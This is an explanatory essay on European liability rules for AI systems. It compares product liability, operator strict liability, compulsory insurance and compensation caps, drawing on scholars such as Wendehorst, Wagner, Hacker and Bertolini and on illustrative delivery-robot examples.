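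Product liability law could also enforce the AI Act, and Wendehorst cites a chapter of the European Law Institute's 2022 draft directive as an illustration. The institute drew on that draft in *ELI Provides Feedback on the European Commission’s Proposal* (2022), which welcomes the reform in general and suggests improvements. Bernhard Koch and Jean-Sébastien Borghetti led the team behind the feedback and Wendehorst chaired it, so the institute's support for reform is not independent of hers.

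### Financial loss and discrimination

The three options concern accidents, but Wendehorst distinguishes two types of risk. Safety risks include death, injury, and damage to property, data and digital systems. Fundamental rights risks include discrimination, manipulation and humiliation. Some harms fall in between. Depression caused by an AI system is a safety risk if a doctor diagnoses it as an illness, while stress or anxiety short of an illness is a fundamental rights risk. Pure economic loss, such as the money a consumer loses when AI manipulates her into buying an overpriced product, is usually closer to a fundamental rights risk, where the law recognises such loss.

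Product liability suits the first type better because product law has a developed idea of what "safe" means. It has no equivalent for fundamental rights, and Wendehorst thinks the law would have to develop one before it could hold manufacturers liable for this type of harm. The AI Act could supply part of that standard. If recruitment software is much less accurate than described and discriminates against women as a result, the inaccuracy could count as a defect. Poor training data or missing records should only affect the burden of proof, because they make a bad result more likely but are not themselves bad results.

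The explainer illustrates the gap with a bank whose flawed scoring system denies a customer credit, forcing her to sell her business below its market price. If a clerk had made the mistake negligently, the bank would usually be liable. Courts do not generally extend that rule to machines, so the bank can "hide behind the AI" if it bought the system from a reputable company and monitored it properly. Wendehorst proposes attributing the system's errors to the bank as if an employee had made them. This would close the gap without making the bank pay for every refusal. But a court would need to decide which machine errors count as negligent, so it would again have to choose between human and system benchmarks.

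Neither Wendehorst nor Hacker wants companies to pay for justified rejections. Wendehorst criticises Parliament's 2020 proposal for combining strict liability with compensation for "significant immaterial harm" that leads to economic loss. Under that proposal, a rejected job applicant could have claimed lost earnings even if the software had assessed her fairly and correctly.

Hacker differs more from Wagner on pure economic loss, which Hacker wants the PLD to cover at least for high-risk systems. In cases about credit scoring or recruitment software, claimants would benefit from presumptions, not strict liability. Hacker would impose strict liability for pure economic loss only where the system is prohibited or is one of the few high-risk ones that should cause no harm but whose typical damage is financial. Hacker says this strict liability would affect none of the major high-risk categories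 in the economy.

Wagner considers even a general rule of negligence liability for pure economic loss unacceptable, and strict liability more so. Wagner relies on the American judge Benjamin Cardozo's warning that accountants could become liable to an "indeterminate class" of people for one careless slip. This concern is serious where strangers rely on published information, such as a company's accounts. It is less convincing when a bank refuses a loan, because the bank knows whom it has rejected. The amount of liability is still hard to predict, since one rejected applicant may only miss a holiday while another may lose her business.

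Wagner argues that discrimination cases require a court to weigh competing interests, which product liability does not provide for. Wagner also doubts that software discriminates more than human decision-makers, whose biases often go unnoticed. But Wagner does not rule out compensation, because in countries such as Germany, breach of a law that protects individuals can itself be grounds for a claim, and the AI Act may be such a law.

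Hacker replies that the public does expect products not to discriminate, and that courts should consider this case by case when deciding whether a product is defective. Hacker also wanted the AILD to state that it covered discrimination claims. The EU's Court of Justice treats liability for discrimination as independent of fault, so a narrow reading of a directive on fault-based claims might have excluded such claims.

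Under the final PLD, finding a discriminatory defect helps only people who suffer a type of damage the directive covers. Suppose the invented diagnostic tool misses one tumour per 1,000 among men and three among women, and equal numbers of each have the disease. It still misses two per 1,000 on average, compared with the doctors' five. A woman whose cancer spreads undetected has suffered a personal injury, so she can argue that the tool is defective because it works less well for women.

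## Should operators be strictly liable and obliged to insure?

The PLD lets the pedestrian with the broken wrist claim from the company that made the delivery robot, but not from the grocery chain that runs it. Two years before the Commission made its proposals, Parliament had asked it to make the operators of the most dangerous systems strictly liable, an idea that came from the Commission's own expert group.

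### The expert group and Parliament's draft

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, recommends strict liability for technology that operates in non-private places and may typically cause significant harm. For the time being, this meant fairly heavy and fast machines that move through public space, such as vehicles, drones and delivery robots. The group excluded smart home appliances and doubted that strict liability should cover surgical and factory robots, because few people come near them and those people have other protection, patients through contracts and workers through accident compensation schemes. But if a factory's transport robot strays into the street and hits a passer-by, the factory should be strictly liable. The group reasoned that people hurt by similar dangers should have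 similar claims, and did not think that the novelty of a technology justified strict liability.

The experts debated at length whether the manufacturer or the owner should pay. Once machines replace human drivers, malfunctions will cause most accidents, and the manufacturer can prevent those most cheaply. But the owner decides when, where and why the machine runs, and benefits from it. A liable manufacturer would also pass its insurance costs on to the owner through the price.

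The group chose the operator as the liable party and distinguished two kinds. The *frontend operator* primarily decides on the use of the system and benefits from it, as the grocery chain does. The *backend operator* continuously defines the system's features and provides essential support, for example by updating the robot's maps and software. The group proposed strict liability for whichever has more control over the risk. Wendehorst, who sat on the group, says this division was her idea in a chapter of *Responsible AI Liability Schemes* (2022), edited by Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues.

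The European Parliament adopted the division in its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), which had a complete draft regulation attached. The resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

| | High-risk systems | All other AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's liability | Strict | Fault-based, with fault presumed |
| Operator's defence | Force majeure, meaning an extraordinary outside event | Force majeure, or proof of proper care |
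| Maximum compensation | €2 million for death or injury; €1 million for property damage and for significant immaterial harm that leads to economic loss | Set by national law |
| Insurance | Compulsory | No duty in the draft |

An annex was supposed to list the high-risk systems, but Parliament left it blank. According to Wendehorst, an earlier list had met heavy resistance because of its inconsistencies. Members therefore agreed on how to treat high-risk systems without settling which systems belonged in that category, and this may help explain the size of the majority.

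For all other systems, the operator had to prove that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed every available update. Wendehorst objected that the wording seemed to require proof of all these steps even where a missing update could not have caused the damage. If a hacker caused the harm and could not be found or could not pay, the operator had to pay even if it was not at fault.

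The draft made frontend and backend operators jointly liable, so a victim could claim the full amount from either. The one that paid could then recover a share from the other according to how much control each had. But a backend operator that also counted as the manufacturer came under the PLD, which requires a defect. Wagner notes that a manufacturer that kept supplying data and services after the sale would more or less have been the backend operator. Strict liability might therefore have fallen mainly on companies like the grocery chain, even where the manufacturer had more control. Scholars disagreed about whether the draft excluded strict claims against such manufacturers or merely gave the PLD priority.

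### Wagner's objection

The Commission abandoned operator liability in 2022 and concentrated on manufacturers. Wagner welcomed this without reservation and hoped that Parliament's approach would "remain buried".

Wagner argues that strict liability would give operators an incentive to take precautions that are not available to them. The driver of an ordinary car chooses its speed and direction, but in a self-driving car the same person is a passenger, and nobody would make bus passengers pay for the bus's accidents. The manufacturer programs the car, usually keeps changing it through updates, and can make it safer year after year. It even has to prevent the passenger from interfering, because interference would be dangerous.

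Wagner also denies that victims need the new rule. Operators remain liable for fault, and national strict liability already covers the best-known hazards, whether a person or a program is in control. In 2021 the German legislature confirmed that its strict liability rules for cars apply to autonomous ones.

The owner of a self-driving car is comparable to a bus passenger, but a grocery chain that runs pavement robots is more like the bus company, because it chooses the robots, the routes and the hours. Some of these choices are plainly careless, as in the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' example of a retailer that keeps flying its delivery drones in a storm that was forecast, which would make the retailer liable for fault as well. Other choices, such as sending out twice as many robots, add risk without being careless. Fault liability does not cover that added risk, and national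 strict liability does not clearly cover pavement robots either, at least in countries without a general rule of strict liability for things.

### Who buys the sensor, and who cancels the trip?

Economists distinguish between how carefully someone carries out an activity (the care level) and how much of it they do (the activity level). Wagner's argument about control mainly concerns the care level, but the case for operator liability is stronger for the activity level.

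An invented example shows the difference. Each trip by a delivery robot earns the operator €3 after running costs, which is the trip's whole benefit, and causes €5 of expected harm to pedestrians. A better sensor, which either company could fit, costs €1 per trip and halves the harm. If the robot runs, the sensor is worth buying because it prevents €2.50 of harm for €1. But even with the sensor, the trip costs €3.50 (€1 for the sensor and €2.50 in remaining harm) and brings in only €3, so it would be better not to make it.

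| Rule | Who buys the sensor? | Does the robot make the trip? |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability | The operator | Yes, the operator keeps €2 and pedestrians bear €2.50 of harm |
| Strict operator liability | Nobody, because there is no trip | No, the operator would lose €0.50 |
| Strict manufacturer liability, robot sold at a fixed price | The manufacturer | Yes, an extra trip costs the operator nothing more |
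| Strict manufacturer liability, charge for each trip | The manufacturer, for trips worth making | No, the charge of €3.50 is more than the trip earns |

Under fault-based liability, an operator without the sensor would owe €2.50 per trip for the accidents the sensor could have prevented. The operator therefore buys the sensor, owes nothing for the remaining accidents and sends the robot out. This assumes that victims can prove the operator was at fault for not using the sensor. If they cannot, the operator can skip the sensor, save the euro it costs and still owe nothing.

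Wagner answers the argument about activity with the charge per trip. A manufacturer can set its prices according to use, as motor insurers already do, so the operator pays for each trip without being liable. This is plausible for robots that depend on the manufacturer's cloud service, because the manufacturer can see how far they travel. It is less plausible for a machine that the manufacturer has no contact with after the sale. A charge per kilometre is also the same past a school at noon as on an empty street at night, unless the manufacturer collects and uses data on when and where the robot travels.

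Wagner wants to keep the defect requirement, but a robot with the better sensor might well not be defective. The manufacturer would then owe nothing for the remaining €2.50 of harm and would have no reason to include it in the charge. The operator would pay €1 for the sensor, keep €2 and make the trip, just as under fault-based liability. Pricing by use replaces operator liability only if the manufacturer is strictly liable even without a defect.

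Supporters of operator liability similarly reply on care that liable operators will demand safer products. Suppose a trip earns €4 instead of €3. Without the sensor, a strictly liable chain would lose €1 on the trip. With it, the chain would have €1.50 left after paying for the remaining harm, so it would pay up to €1.50 more per trip for a robot with the sensor. A manufacturer that can supply the sensor for €1 could therefore profit from doing so. The chain can thus influence the robot's safety without controlling its software.

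For this to work, buyers must be able to tell which robot is safer. A company with hundreds of robots has its own accident records and can bargain over the price, but a household with one robotic lawnmower has neither advantage. Wagner's objection is therefore much stronger for consumers than for businesses. Hacker's scheme likewise treats professional operators more strictly than consumers.

### What the word "operator" covers

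Wendehorst would combine operator liability with product liability, making operators strictly liable for physically dangerous machines in public spaces and relaxing the defect requirement for manufacturers. Her chapter illustrates the advantage of strict liability with a smart watering system that floods a building. The fault may lie in the system, in a humidity sensor bought separately or in another company's weather data, but the water plainly came from the system's pipes. Whoever is strictly liable for the system, whether its operator or its manufacturer, therefore has to pay.

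The European Law Institute is more cautious. Koch, Borghetti and colleagues (2022), in *ELI Response to the Public Consultation on Civil Liability*, consider strict liability only for AI that is inherently dangerous to use, and they do not think the AI Act's high-risk category meets this test. They ask why someone hit by a self-driving car should have an easier claim than someone hit by an ordinary one. For other systems, they suggest courts could presume a breach of duty unless the defendant disproves it.

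Koch and colleagues take as their model the liability of animal keepers in many European countries. When a dog bites, the victim can rarely identify the mistake in its training that caused the bite, and the keeper is presumed to be at fault unless he shows that he took proper care. Koch and colleagues would use such presumptions sparingly, mainly where the victim would face disproportionate difficulty or cost. Like Wagner, they also justify the presumption by its effect on designers and producers, who may be best placed to avoid the risk. Four of the seven had sat on the expert group behind the 2019 report, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than it looks.

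Bertolini goes furthest towards strict liability. His 2025 study for Parliament proposes that a single operator should be strictly liable for each high-risk system, so that the victim has only one party to claim against. The pedestrian would not have to find out whether the sensor, the software or the chain's staff caused the swerve. The operator would compensate her, insure against the risk and recover money from any other companies that were responsible. Courts would then have little need for disclosure orders and presumptions. Bertolini ranked this above a fault-based rule for high-risk systems, an unchanged AILD and having no AILD at all, which is what the Commission chose.

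Bertolini and Wagner disagree about the purpose of liability. Wagner sees no reason to favour operator liability if the aim is to prevent harm. Bertolini finds no evidence that product liability has made manufacturers invest more in safety, and credits safety legislation and the fear of a bad reputation more. He thinks liability law should mainly compensate people for harm that happens even when everyone takes care. That is a good argument for strict liability, but it does not by itself show that the operator should bear it. Victims could also bring all their claims against a strictly liable manufacturer, although a pedestrian injured by a delivery robot is more likely to know who operated it than who made it.

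Part of the disagreement comes from the different meanings of "operator".

| Author | Who is the operator? | Who would be strictly liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies | Whoever controls the risk and benefits, at the frontend or the backend | The operator with more control |
| European Parliament | The same two kinds, but "a degree of control" is enough | Both for high-risk systems, with the PLD applying to backend operators that are manufacturers |
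| Koch and colleagues | The "keeper", who controls the object and benefits from it | The keeper, for inherently dangerous AI only |
| Hacker | The professional user | Manufacturer and professional user, for certain high-risk systems |
| Bertolini | Whoever controls the system and profits from it, or else the AI Act's "provider" and "deployer" | The single operator of a high-risk system |
| Wagner | The user, who has lost most control | No operator beyond existing national rules |

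The expert group would call a company that develops self-driving taxis, updates them and runs the fleet both frontend and backend operator, while Wagner would call it the manufacturer. They agree that it should be liable for its taxis and disagree only about whether the victim must show a defect. The choice of defendant matters when two companies share the work, as with the grocery chain and the robot's developer. The expert group would then ask which company had more control, which the pedestrian could hardly know. It therefore wanted the legislature to name the liable operator for each technology. For highly automated cars, for example, that could be the company that runs the system and enters the car in the national register.

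Bertolini's proposal needs the same kind of decision. If the law replaced his definition with the AI Act's terms and made both provider and deployer liable, the victim would have two defendants again. It is also difficult to decide which systems strict liability should cover. In *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Bertolini and Episcopo criticised the distinction between high-risk and low-risk applications because it could create legal uncertainty. A statutory list reduces that uncertainty, but the AI Act's list includes recruitment and credit scoring software, which Hacker would exempt from strict liability.

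### Compulsory insurance

Strict liability does little for an injured pedestrian if the operator cannot pay. Parliament's draft, modelled on motor insurance, would have required the frontend operator of a high-risk system to insure the system's operation and the backend operator to insure its own services. An existing policy would have been enough if it covered the amounts in the draft, so the owner of a self-driving car would not necessarily have needed a second policy.

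Lawyers usually justify compulsory insurance as a way to protect victims if the defendant is insolvent. Economists add that a company with few assets has too little reason to be careful. If a start-up owns €50,000 and its robot causes €2 million of harm, it loses only the €50,000. If the insurance premium reflects the risk, the company has to pay for that risk before any accident happens.

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies warned against requiring insurance under every strict liability rule. It considered compulsory insurance more suitable when harm was more frequent or severe and operators were less likely to be able to pay for it themselves. If the scheme is modelled on motor insurance, victims might also need a direct claim against the insurer and a fund that covers accidents caused by uninsured or unidentified machines.

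The main practical obstacle is that insurers base premiums on past claims, and a new technology has few. A law requiring a policy that no insurer will sell in effect bans the technology. The expert group suggested that operators could provide other financial security instead. Parliament hoped that better access to the data AI systems generate would help insurers estimate the risk. It also wanted the Commission to examine policies attached to the product rather than to the responsible person. Such a policy could spare the pedestrian much of the argument over who the operator was.

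Insurance Europe, the federation of Europe's national insurance associations, argues for contractual freedom, under which insurers and their customers decide what to cover and on what terms. Insurers have an obvious interest in not having to sell policies designed by legislators, but the expert group, mostly academics, shared the federation's worry about missing data. Parliament, by contrast, worried that leaving compulsory insurance entirely to the market would produce uniform policies with disproportionately high premiums and lead operators to buy the cheapest cover instead of the best.

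### Caps on compensation

A cap makes risks easier to insure because the insurer knows the most it can lose. The expert group mentioned caps as a partial remedy for missing data and pointed out that strict liability laws often contain them. But a cap can leave victims without full compensation. Under Parliament's draft, everyone harmed by the same operation of a system would have shared a maximum of €2 million. If a robot vehicle had injured four people and each had suffered €1 million of harm, they would have received €500,000 each.

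Wagner doubts that caps are needed but, if there were a good reason to limit liability, would prefer an open cap to making AI systems legal persons that pay their own damages, an idea Parliament floated in 2017. Such a legal person could pay only as much as its capital or insurance allowed, and the victim would bear the rest. A cap also leaves the victim to bear any loss above its limit, and it weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. If operators' liability were capped now, manufacturers' liability under the PLD would still be uncapped. Someone with €3 million of injuries could therefore recover the last million from the manufacturer if the robot was defective. Otherwise she would need another basis, such as the parallel fault-based claim that the expert group wanted to preserve.

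Capping the amount does not make every kind of harm insurable. Wendehorst criticised Parliament's inclusion of immaterial harm partly because the possible claims were endless and therefore difficult to insure. Koch and colleagues strongly advised against including it because it fits poorly into national law.

Parliament also wanted strict liability for systems missing from the high-risk list if they repeatedly caused serious harm. Adding such a system to the list would have had retroactive effect from the first proven incident, so its operator could have been strictly liable for accidents that happened before the operator had to insure. Parliament rejected a publicly funded EU scheme to fill gaps in insurance, but suggested special compensation funds for harm from systems that were not yet on the list.
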